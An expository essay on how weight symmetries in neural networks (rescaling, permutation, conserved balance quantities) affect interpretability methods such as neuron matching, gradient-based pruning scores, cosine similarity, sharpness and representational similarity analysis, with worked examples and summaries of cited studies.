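In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) extend the exact solution to two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They assume the conserved matrix is diagonal and every hidden unit starts with the same imbalance. A balanced network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and the strength of each pattern follows an S-shaped curve. In a very unbalanced network, all the patterns approach their final strengths at the same exponential rate, which depends on the imbalance and not on the data.

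### Imbalance has a different effect in ReLU networks

A large outgoing weight leads to lazy training in a linear network, but according to Kunin and colleagues it can have the opposite effect in a two-layer ReLU network. The direction of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. If small incoming weights change direction quickly, the neuron soon responds to different examples, and the kernel changes even though the weights have moved only a short distance. With large incoming weights, the directions stay almost fixed and training mainly adjusts how strongly each neuron contributes.

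To test this, Kunin and colleagues trained a wide "student" ReLU network on data generated by a narrow "teacher" network. They varied the balance between the student's layers without changing its starting function. With two inputs and a small starting function, students with large outgoing weights developed neurons that lined up closely with the teacher's, while students with large incoming weights did not. In a version with 100 inputs, small starting functions with large outgoing weights also gave the lowest error on new data.

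This is the strongest evidence against the sceptics because it concerns what an interpretability researcher would look for. The two students began training with equivalent weights, but only the first student's neurons would let someone inspecting them recover the units that generated the data.

The same paper reports effects in more realistic networks. In image classifiers, changing how fast the first layer learned relative to the others changed how closely its filters resembled edge detectors. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, starting with smaller token embeddings substantially shortened the time to grokking, the sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training set. The embeddings made up less than 6% of the parameters. These experiments show that the relative size of the starting weights matters, but not that a conserved quantity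 is responsible, since the laws do not hold exactly in such training.

### What the starting values leave in the final weights

When the learned function is the same, the starting imbalance can still affect which layer reflects the structure of the task. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns two patterns with strengths 3 and 1. In a balanced network, the squared singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly it carries each pattern, are also 3 and 1. Now suppose the outgoing weights start larger, so that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is 10 times the identity matrix. By Dominé and colleagues' formula, the final squared singular values are

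W₁: √(3² + 5²) − 5 ≈ 0.83 and √(1² + 5²) − 5 ≈ 0.10
W₂: √(3² + 5²) + 5 ≈ 10.83 and √(1² + 5²) + 5 ≈ 10.10

The second layer now treats the two patterns almost equally, and the difference between them appears mainly in the small weights of the first layer. Dominé and colleagues conclude that the layer with small starting weights becomes specific to the task, while the layer with large ones remains largely generic. A researcher examining only W₂ could miss most of what the network had learned about the patterns' relative importance.

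The final networks compute the same function, so they respond identically to noise in their inputs, but they respond differently to noise in their weights. The balanced network is the most robust to weight noise when there are as many inputs as outputs. The networks also adapt differently to further training. When Dominé and colleagues rebalanced pretrained linear networks before fine-tuning them on new data, networks with larger outgoing weights learned faster and performed better than nearly balanced ones.

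An example from Nguyen and Montúfar shows how starting values can create structure that the task does not contain. Their 2 × 2 linear network learns to multiply its input by a constant α. If C₀ is the starting value of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ and training reaches zero loss, then at the end

W₁W₁ᵀ = (C₀ + √(C₀² + 4α²I)) / 2

where I is the identity matrix. This determines the singular values of W₁, and also its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The same holds for W₂, which must equal αW₁⁻¹.

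Take α = 1, so the network learns to copy its input. The condition number depends on the eigenvalues of C₀:

| Eigenvalues of C₀ | Singular values of final W₁ | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.82 and 1 | 1.82 |
| 3 and −3 | 1.82 and 0.55 | 3.30 |

The task treats every input direction alike. In the last row, however, W₁ stretches one direction 3.3 times as much as another, and W₂ reverses the distortion. The difference comes entirely from the starting weights, so someone who looked only at W₁ might wrongly conclude that one direction matters more to the network. The conserved quantities do not determine which input direction W₁ stretches more, because the remaining rotation is free.

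### Reading a model and explaining its training

The sceptics are right that C can't be used to infer what a finished model has learned. C is not a property of the function the model computes, and under gradient flow it does not depend on the training data. The stretched matrix in the last example shows how C can be mistaken for learned structure.

The conserved quantities can still offer some insight into model internals. Explaining why a network has certain features, as opposed to describing them, requires knowing the causes that acted during training. In the student–teacher experiment, the starting balance was one of those causes. The value of C alone would not identify the features, but together with the data and the rest of the starting weights, it helps explain why they formed.

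It is unclear how far this explanation extends to large language models. The exact results cover linear and two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which does not conserve C. The starting balance could still matter if features form before its influence fades. This is plausible because the kernels of ordinary networks change substantially early in training. One could test this directly by training language models from starting weights that compute the same function but have different balances, then comparing the features they develop.

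## Why does the same feature end up in different neurons in different training runs?

Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, doesn't change the network's function or how it learns. Nothing in a standard architecture or training method ties a feature to a particular neuron. The random starting weights determine which neuron takes which role, so a second run will probably put the same feature in a different neuron. Permutations are discrete symmetries and give no conserved quantity, but they restrict which weights training can reach.

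### Training commutes with swapping neurons

Let P be the matrix that reorders the full list of weights when we swap two neurons. Since L(Pθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ, the chain rule gives

∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ)

A step of gradient descent from the swapped weights therefore leads to

Pθ − ηP∇L(θ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

We get the same result whether we swap the neurons before the step or after it. Mathematicians call this permutation equivariance. It also holds for SGD when both runs use the same batches, and for momentum, weight decay and Adam, which apply the same rule to every weight. Rescaling before the step gives a different result from rescaling after it, as we saw with the smallest network.

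For example, take a network with two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x)

Suppose we train the network to output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1, as |x| does. The table shows where gradient flow ends from three starting points.

| Neuron 1 starts at (w, v) | Neuron 2 starts at (w, v) | Neuron 1 ends at | Neuron 2 ends at | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | \|x\| |
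| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | \|x\| |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | ReLU(x) |

Swapping the starting weights swaps the final roles. In the last row the neurons start out identical, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Together they act as a single neuron with twice the outgoing weight, and no single ReLU neuron can compute |x|. Random starting weights prevent this by making the neurons different.

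The usual initialization methods draw every neuron's weights in a layer from the same distribution. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes every ordering of the neurons equally likely at the start, and that equivariant training keeps them equally likely. The order of the training examples may affect which features a network learns, but it doesn't make a feature more likely to end up in any particular neuron. If two runs of GPT-2 small learned exactly the same 3,072 neurons in some layer, on average only one would be in the same position in both runs. Some architectures fix part of each neuron's weights in advance, which can make a feature end up in the same neuron every time.

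### Merged and dead neurons

Once two neurons are identical, training keeps them identical, so the weights at which they match form an invariant set. Randomly initialized neurons are almost never exactly identical, but training can move them towards this set. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) explains when training moves towards such a set for any symmetry that acts as a reflection.

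Swapping two neurons reflects the weights across the set of points where the two neurons are identical. At these points, both neurons get the same gradient, so a gradient step keeps them identical. This holds for every minibatch, so noise from sampling the data cannot make them differ either.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards the mirror. If two corresponding weights are 3 and 1, their squares add up to 10. Replacing both with their average, 2, lowers the sum to 8. The data may pull the other way, because two different neurons can usually fit them better than two copies. Let s be the distance from the mirror. Flipping the sign of s leaves the loss unchanged, so near the mirror the loss has no term proportional to s and is approximately

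L(s) ≈ L(0) + ½(h + λ)s²

where h is the curvature due to the data and λ is the strength of weight decay. If h is negative, the data push the neurons apart, but they still merge if λ is greater than −h.

Noise can merge neurons even without weight decay. Suppose half of the minibatches have curvature 4 and the other half have curvature −5. The average is −0.5, so gradient descent on the full data moves away from the mirror. But with a step size of 0.1, SGD multiplies the distance from the mirror, s, by 0.6 on one kind of batch and by 1.5 on the other. Over a typical pair of steps, s changes by a factor of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the neurons gradually merge. With a step size of 0.01, the factor is 0.96 × 1.05 ≈ 1.01, and they separate. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024), a paper on preventing such collapses, also links them to a high ratio of learning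 rate to batch size.

A tanh neuron has a second reflection symmetry, which flips the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights. The flip leaves these weights unchanged only when they are all zero. A neuron that reaches this point is dead, and gradient descent cannot revive it.

Ziyin's clearest evidence comes from linear regression. Replacing each weight with a product of two weights adds a rescaling symmetry, which includes sign flips. SGD at high learning rates then drove many of the weights to zero, which it did not do at any learning rate without the symmetry. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the neurons of the last hidden layer formed groups with strongly correlated activations when training used weight decay, but rarely without it. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence, since neurons that detect the same class would correlate even if they were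 not copies.

Merged neurons can make experiments on a single model misleading. Switching off one of two identical neurons removes only half of their joint contribution to the next layer, so each neuron looks less important than the feature it carries.

### Lining up two runs

If two runs learn the same features in a different order, reordering the neurons of one should make its weights resemble the other's. Researchers usually test this by averaging the weights. Two networks A and B have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the straight line between them:

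θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The first two rows of the table show that a difference in neuron order alone can create a barrier. Both networks compute |x| perfectly, but halfway between them w₁ and w₂ are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the two sets of weights identical and removes the barrier.

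In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by SGD in sufficiently wide networks can have their neurons permuted so that no loss barrier remains between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of this idea, in which each pair of networks may need its own permutation, from a strong version, in which a single permutation of each network is enough to connect them all to one another. Only the strong version would give neurons a common numbering across many runs.

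Trying every permutation is impossible. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings, according to Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*. They also prove that finding the permutation that brings two deep networks' weights closest together is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Their approximate method, called weight matching, works on one layer at a time:

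1. Leave network A as it is, and start with network B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights. Use the current ordering of B's neighbouring layers.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms can do quickly, and reorder B's layer to match.
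4. Go through the other hidden layers in random order, and repeat until no pairing changes.

The method needs no data and takes between seconds and a few minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing neurons by their activations on the same inputs, and they tried a much slower method that searches for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between ResNet-20 networks, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Matching failed for narrow networks and early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two good solutions that no permutation can connect, so any connectivity must come partly from which solutions SGD finds. *Robustness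 and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) later found a much larger loss of performance after merging than the original paper reported.

The starting weights seem to largely settle which neuron ends up with which role. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Benzing and colleagues, who found that a permutation computed at the end of training can also connect the networks' starting weights. Early failures therefore do not mean that the roles are still undecided at that stage.

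### What a barrier can and cannot show

A barrier may remain even when most neurons have a reasonable match. If the activations of two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only 70% of that variance. The loss of variance can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) found that neurons deep in an averaged network become nearly constant, and proposed rescaling the activations to restore their variance.

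The absence of a loss barrier doesn't prove that two networks' neurons match, either. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without aligning them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, averaging lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 points after weight matching. Shuffling one network's neurons at random before averaging did little harm. Rescaling the averaged network's output scores also nearly eliminated the loss barrier.

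They explain this by showing that each layer of the averaged network approximately computes the sum of the two original layers' outputs, scaled down. The merged network therefore behaves like an ensemble of the two originals, even though their neurons do not correspond. This behavior depends on weight matrices that use only a few of their available dimensions, which weight decay encourages. Ainsworth and colleagues' success with ResNet-20 also relied on a very wide network, so the low barrier they found is weak evidence that the paired neurons do the same job.

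### Alignment of transformers

According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight-line connectivity usually fails for raw weights but often appears after researchers account for symmetries. In transformers, permutations alone are not enough. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* tested pairs of small models trained from different starting weights. Permutations lowered the barrier from 1.69 to 0.45 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and from 4.35 to 1.58 for six-layer language models of the GPT-2 type. Also allowing rotations of the residual stream lowered the barriers to 0.00 and 0.41. The further training that produced these results hardly changed the pairing of MLP neurons and attention heads. Almost all of the improvement came from adjusting the rotation.

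Working with larger datasets, Tran and colleagues (2026) reset parts of a transformer to random weights, retrained those parts several times and tried to connect the resulting models. They could reliably connect the models when they reset only the first attention layer. In six-layer models, choosing the best order of the heads still left roughly 60–90% of the loss barrier. Also aligning the query, key, value and output coordinates inside each head reduced it to 7–12%.

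When they reset all the attention and MLP blocks, they found connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text collections, despite many attempts with different head orderings and random seeds. This does not refute the conjecture for transformers, because the complete symmetries of a deep transformer are unknown, and even with a full list, no general method could rule out a better alignment.

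### How many neurons recur?

A direct way to look for shared neurons is to compare their activations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using two sizes of GPT-2 and five models of each size, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size and averaged the four correlations.

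With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will arise by chance. To measure this baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They called a neuron universal if its original correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. By this measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family.

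Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another when the text was about medicine. Universal neurons tended to have large weights and activate rarely. A neuron's best match tended to lie at a similar depth in the other model.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. They compared one pair of models at a time and used less text, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues'. The share also depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6.

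Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the other neurons changed them very little. If this is right, about 94% of the MLP neurons would be nearly dispensable, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

These counts show that the GPT-2 runs differ by more than a permutation of their neurons. A permutation alone would give every neuron a perfectly correlated partner in every other run, but most have no closely correlated partner. The models may still share features that each spreads over several neurons in its own way, though reordering neurons cannot reveal them.

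### Which claims depend on the numbering?

Permuting neurons changes only their numbering. A neuron that responds to commas in one trained model would still do so if it were numbered differently, and switching it off would have the same effect. Permutation symmetry therefore doesn't affect whether an explanation of a neuron in a single model is correct.

The claim that neuron 217 also responds to commas in another run has no such support. Averaging by neuron number across runs is also uninformative. If a researcher switches off neuron 217 in each of 100 separately trained models and averages the increase in loss, the expected result is the same as for any other neuron number in the layer, because every number is equally likely to receive any role. That result is the average over the whole layer. Even if each model has a few crucial neurons and many unimportant ones, the averages will hide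 the difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as the share of neurons that respond to commas or the effect of each model's most important neuron.

Researchers can also match the neurons before comparing runs, but a matching algorithm pairs every neuron with some partner, even when the other network has learned nothing similar. So they need to check how well each pair's activations agree.

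Models fine-tuned from the same base model, however, start with the same neurons in the same order. Neuron 217 in one copy is the natural counterpart of neuron 217 in another, although fine-tuning may have changed what either neuron does. Ito and colleagues note that averaging the weights of such models is known to work well.

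## Can the size of a weight or gradient show what matters in a network?

Unlike reordering, rescaling changes the sizes of weights and gradients. Researchers often use these sizes to score how much each part of a network matters. They may then remove the lowest-scoring parts to make the model smaller (pruning) or study the highest-scoring ones.

For example, multiplying an attention head's query weights by a positive number c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every output unchanged. The table shows the effect of c = 4 on a head whose query and key weights each have norm 3 and gradient norm 0.4.

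| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of query weights | 3 | 12 |
| Norm of key weights | 3 | 0.75 |
| Norm of query gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Norm of key gradient | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Combined gradient norm | 0.57 | 1.60 |

The key gradient quadruples because the queries are four times as large, so a small change to the key weights has four times the effect on the attention scores. The head's combined gradient almost triples, even though the head attends to the same tokens as before. The size of its weights is no better a guide to what matters, since the query weights have grown and the key weights have shrunk.

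The same problem affects value and output matrices, ReLU neurons and SwiGLU neurons. It does not affect GPT-2's MLP neurons, because scaling the input to GELU does not scale its output by the same factor. The objection therefore does not apply to Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to have large weights.

### Any ranking is possible

Let g_Q and g_K be the norms of a head's query and key gradients before rescaling. Afterwards the combined gradient S satisfies

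S² = g_Q²/c² + c²·g_K²

If both gradients are nonzero, S has a minimum of √(2·g_Q·g_K) and grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small, so it can take any value above that minimum.

This implies Bum Jun Kim's theorem in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling can put heads in any order. The proof picks target scores that are above every head's minimum and follow the desired order, then solves for the c that gives each head its target. Suppose head A has gradient norms 3 and 3, for a score of 4.24, and head B has 1 and 1, for a score of 1.41. Multiplying B's query weights by 5 and dividing its key weights by 5 changes its gradient norms to 0.2 and 5. Its score rises to 5.00, which puts it ahead of A.

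The theorem requires that each head can be rescaled independently, so in grouped-query attention it applies to whole groups. Kim applied the construction to a trained DistilBERT text classifier. Rescaling the heads in one layer by factors between 0.16 and 4.5 reversed the ranking of all 12 and changed the model's output scores by less than 0.00001.

How misleading a gradient ranking is in an actual model depends on where training has left the weights.

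### An audit of trained models

To test the effect on practical decisions, Kim used the following procedure:

1. Rewrite a trained model using an exact symmetry.
2. Check that both versions give the same outputs, apart from rounding error, and discard the test if they don't.
3. Recompute the gradient scores and compare the rankings.
4. Use each ranking to choose which parts to remove, and compare the pruned models.
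5. Repeat the comparison with a score that should not depend on the scaling.

The models included BERT-family text classifiers, an image classifier, GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and six LoRA adapters. The main series was 66 audits of single layers in the text classifiers, with scales from 0.125 to 10.

In the median audit, the two versions' lists of the three highest-scoring heads had only one head in common, an overlap of 1/3. Two random choices of three heads from the 12 in each layer would also share one head in the median case. But in a larger series on DistilBERT with the same range of scales, the average overlap was 0.51, compared with the 0.25 expected by chance, so the rankings were still somewhat related.

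In one audit, Kim rescaled the query and key weights in every layer of an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim then ranked all 144 heads by gradient in each version and listed the 22 with the lowest scores for removal. The two lists shared 18 heads. Removing the heads on the original weights' list reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92%, close to guessing, while removing those on the rescaled weights' list reduced it only to 94.84%. The original weights' list included every head in the final layer, and the other list left out two of them. The accuracy gap was the largest in 14 audits that ranked heads across a whole model.

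The problem also appeared in text generation. In one layer of GPT-2-medium, the two versions gave entirely different lists of the three lowest-scoring heads. Removing the heads on one list raised perplexity from 46.75 to 46.92, while removing those on the other raised it to 50.09.

### How much distortion occurs without deliberate rescaling?

Scales as extreme as 0.125 or 10 are far outside what Kim found in ordinary models. For eight public text and image classifiers, Kim calculated the factor that would make the norms of each query–key or value–output pair equal, and every factor was between 0.837 and 1.077. Fine-tuning a DistilBERT model for three epochs with AdamW barely changed the balance.

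Kim notes that this fits the conservation laws, under which balanced weights stay balanced. But those laws do not hold under Adam. Another possible explanation is that the paired matrices have the same shape, usually start at similar sizes, and take steps of similar size under Adam.

Because these factors are so close to 1, balancing these models could raise a head's combined gradient by at most about 19% or lower it by at most about 16%. A head whose score is more than 1.43 times another's would therefore still rank above it.

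The mildest tests used scales from 0.5 to 2. In DistilBERT, the top-three lists still overlapped by only 0.79 on average, and in six other combinations of model and task they averaged between 0.56 and 0.74. Kim also applied mild scales to the value–output pairs throughout four models and removed either the 22 lowest-scoring or the 22 highest-scoring of 144 heads. The table shows how many heads the two versions' lists shared and the difference in accuracy between the pruned models, in percentage points.

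| Model and task | Lowest 22: shared heads | Accuracy gap | Highest 22: shared heads | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 20 | 0.46 | 12 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, matching answers to questions | 19 | 0.40 | 13 | 18.47 |
| RoBERTa, recognising paraphrases | 17 | 17.89 | 11 | 7.35 |
| ViT, small photographs | 21 | 0.24 | 15 | 4.35 |

Random lists would share three or four heads on average, so the rankings kept much of their information. Even so, changing a few heads sometimes changed accuracy greatly. In the film-review model, by contrast, the two versions' lists of highest-scoring heads differed in ten places with almost no effect on accuracy, so an accuracy test alone would not have revealed the difference.

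Kim describes the mild range as the closest to natural variation, but it is still much wider. A scale of 2 changes the ratio between two norms by a factor of four, whereas the largest ratio in the public classifiers was 1.43.

Comparing a model's original weights with its balanced weights tells us more about natural imbalance. Kim made this comparison with the paraphrase model, removing 28 heads in four rounds and recomputing the gradients each time. Removing the lowest-scoring heads left accuracy at 89.22% with the original weights and 88.24% with the balanced ones. Removing the highest-scoring heads left it at 68.63% in both cases, while a strongly rescaled copy finished at 82.11%.

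Natural differences in scale between heads therefore probably distort the rankings only slightly in classifiers like these. The evidence is weaker for text-generating models, because Kim did not measure balance in them. Equal norms also do not rule out imbalances between individual coordinates inside a head.

Kim points out that some methods for storing models with fewer bits first move scale from one weight matrix to another. If someone then ranks heads by gradient size, the ranking depends partly on this rescaling.

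### Scores that do not depend on the scaling

Three alternatives identified the same top three heads in both versions in all 66 audits. The most direct is ablation, which removes a head's output and measures how much the model's outputs change. Rescaling leaves the head's output unchanged, so removing the head has the same effect in both versions. The drawback is the computation required, since each head needs a separate run of the model.

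The norm of each weight matrix times the norm of its gradient gives a score that takes less compute. In the opening example, the query matrix scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 before rescaling and 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 afterwards, because the factors of 4 and 1/4 cancel. Some pruning methods instead multiply each weight by its gradient, and this rescaling doesn't change that product either.

Researchers can also balance the weights before measuring them. If the query and key norms are q and k, multiplying the query weights by √(k/q) and dividing the key weights by the same number makes both norms √(qk). Versions that differ only in scale then become identical, so they get the same scores. Equal norms are a convention, though, and making every key norm twice the query norm would also make the scores agree but could give a different ranking.

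The last two methods cancel a single factor for each pair of matrices, but not the general invertible matrices that attention heads also allow. For those, Kim derives a score from the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices, keeping only the part along directions in which small changes to the matrices can move the product. In the smallest network, where the product is p = w₁w₂, this score is |dL/dp|. With a target slope of 1, the score is 0.5 at both (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25), while the norm of the raw gradient is 0.56 at the first point and 1.01 at the second.

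This score applies to a head as a whole, not to a single coordinate inside it. Even ablation depends on the choice of weights at that level. Suppose a LoRA adapter has two internal coordinates, and its two matrices multiply to the identity matrix. The product is a sum of two pieces, one for each coordinate, and equivalent weights can divide it in different ways:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]
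[1 0; 0 1] = [1 10; 0 0] + [0 −10; 0 1]

Here a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Deleting the first coordinate removes a piece of norm 1 in one case and about 10 in the other. Kim proves that the norm of such a piece can be any value at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value.

A score that is the same for all equivalent weights can still select the wrong heads. In the ELECTRA model, the query and key norms were already nearly equal in the original weights, yet removing the heads selected using those weights ruined the model. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it may not predict the effect of removing an entire head.

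### Similarity between embeddings

The same freedom can distort comparisons between learned vectors. People often measure the similarity of two items, such as words or films, by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that these similarities can be arbitrary.

They studied models that recommend items by taking the inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by a number, and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that number, leaves the recommendations unchanged. The table shows how this rescaling can affect two items.

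| First coordinate multiplied by | Item 1 | Item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, −1) | −0.8 |

The same items can therefore look unrelated, similar or opposite in models that make identical recommendations. For a model with as many coordinates as items, Steck and colleagues found a scaling that makes all the items look unrelated, with a cosine of zero between any two different items.

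The penalty used to keep the model simple determines whether training removes this freedom. A penalty on the product of the two embedding matrices leaves the scaling free. Separate penalties on the users' and items' vectors, which resemble weight decay, fix the scaling and leave only rotations free, which do not change cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting similarities are unique but not necessarily the most meaningful. They suggest training the model on cosines directly, or comparing users by the model's predictions for them instead of their embeddings.

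Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training method instead of the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, a coordinate usually can't be rescaled, because that would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions.

Bouhsine's proof that fixing the vectors' lengths removes the freedom to rescale coordinates fails for some special arrangements. The vectors (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) have length 1 and cosine 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. Such arrangements are rare when there are at least as many items as coordinates, so the advice is sound for most practical cases.

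*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains that an invertible change of coordinates preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change the angles between them. In a transformer, the effect depends on which vectors we compare. With RMSNorm, the known symmetries of the residual stream are rotations, so they preserve the cosine between two token embeddings. The keys inside an attention head can also be stretched without changing the model's output, and this can change the cosine between two keys.

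### Flat and sharp minima

Researchers encountered the problem earlier when studying generalisation, or how well a network performs on new data. According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks generalise better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling undermines the usual measures of flatness in ReLU networks.

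In the smallest network, moving along the valley floor from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the largest curvature from 2 to 100.01, although the two networks are equivalent and so generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with nonzero curvature has equivalent weights with arbitrarily large curvature. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low. This volume is infinite for every minimum in which neither layer's weights are all zero, so it cannot distinguish between these minima.

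These results do not rule out a correlation between flatness and generalisation among the minima that training finds. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had found such a correlation. Later researchers developed adaptive sharpness, which measures the effect of changing each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling the weights in a way that preserves the network's function does not change the measure.

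In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with transformers and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, even after they removed the effect of rescaling. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data.

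da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that adaptive sharpness fails in transformers because it ignores the invertible matrices that can pass between the paired weights of an attention head. They defined a measure that accounts for this larger symmetry and found a strong correlation with generalisation in transformers that classify text and images. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) supports the approach with theorems that connect flatness to generalisation once the symmetries have been removed.

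*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) is more cautious about using invariance to choose a measure. It treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but also tests measures that lack it, because a measure that rescaling doesn't affect may still change under other symmetries or have other defects.

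## Does the geometry of hidden activations reveal the computation?

Researchers often compare a layer's responses to many inputs to see which inputs produce similar responses. They call this pattern of similarities the layer's representational geometry. Reordering or rotating the layer's coordinates leaves the geometry unchanged, but stretching some coordinates or adding unused neurons can change it almost completely without affecting the output. The geometry is therefore evidence about the computation only if we can also assume something about which weights the network has, out of all those that would give the same output.

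### Measuring similarity

The representational similarity matrix (RSM) is the table of inner products between a layer's activations for each pair of inputs. If each column of a matrix H holds the layer's activations for one input, the RSM is HᵀH.

Suppose two ReLU neurons have activations (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) for inputs A, B and C. Multiplying the second neuron's activations by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged.

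| Pair | Inner product before | Inner product after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 16 |

Before the change, B has a larger inner product with A than with C. Afterwards it has a larger one with C.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of inner products, using each pair of inputs once. The correlation between the two columns above is −0.04, so RSA would show no resemblance between two networks that compute the same function. Some versions of RSA use distances or correlations between activations instead of inner products. A related score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also compares tables of inner products, after subtracting averages.

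Both methods work on systems with different numbers of neurons, because they need only responses to the same inputs. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes comparisons between people, brain areas and species, and between brains and artificial networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies 25 small GPT-2 models trained on five collections of text or code. It uses CKA to compare the models with one another and RSA to compare them with brain responses to the same text.

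### Linear networks

Researchers often take a high similarity score as a sign that two systems process information in similar ways. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, tested this inference mathematically in two-layer linear networks. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ preserves the function W₂W₁x, but if the columns of X are the inputs, the RSM changes from

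XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀAᵀAW₁X

If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity matrix and the RSM stays the same. Other choices of A usually change it.

In one demonstration, a network learned where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task while the items' hidden activations together formed a picture of an elephant. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) had a clear structure that did not reflect the hierarchy.

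The reverse can also happen. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activations but can compute different functions.

Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions. When they did not limit the size of the weights or activations, RSA scores varied unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Linear regression, which researchers use to predict one system's activations from another's, had a similar problem. Its accuracy depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the networks computed the same function.

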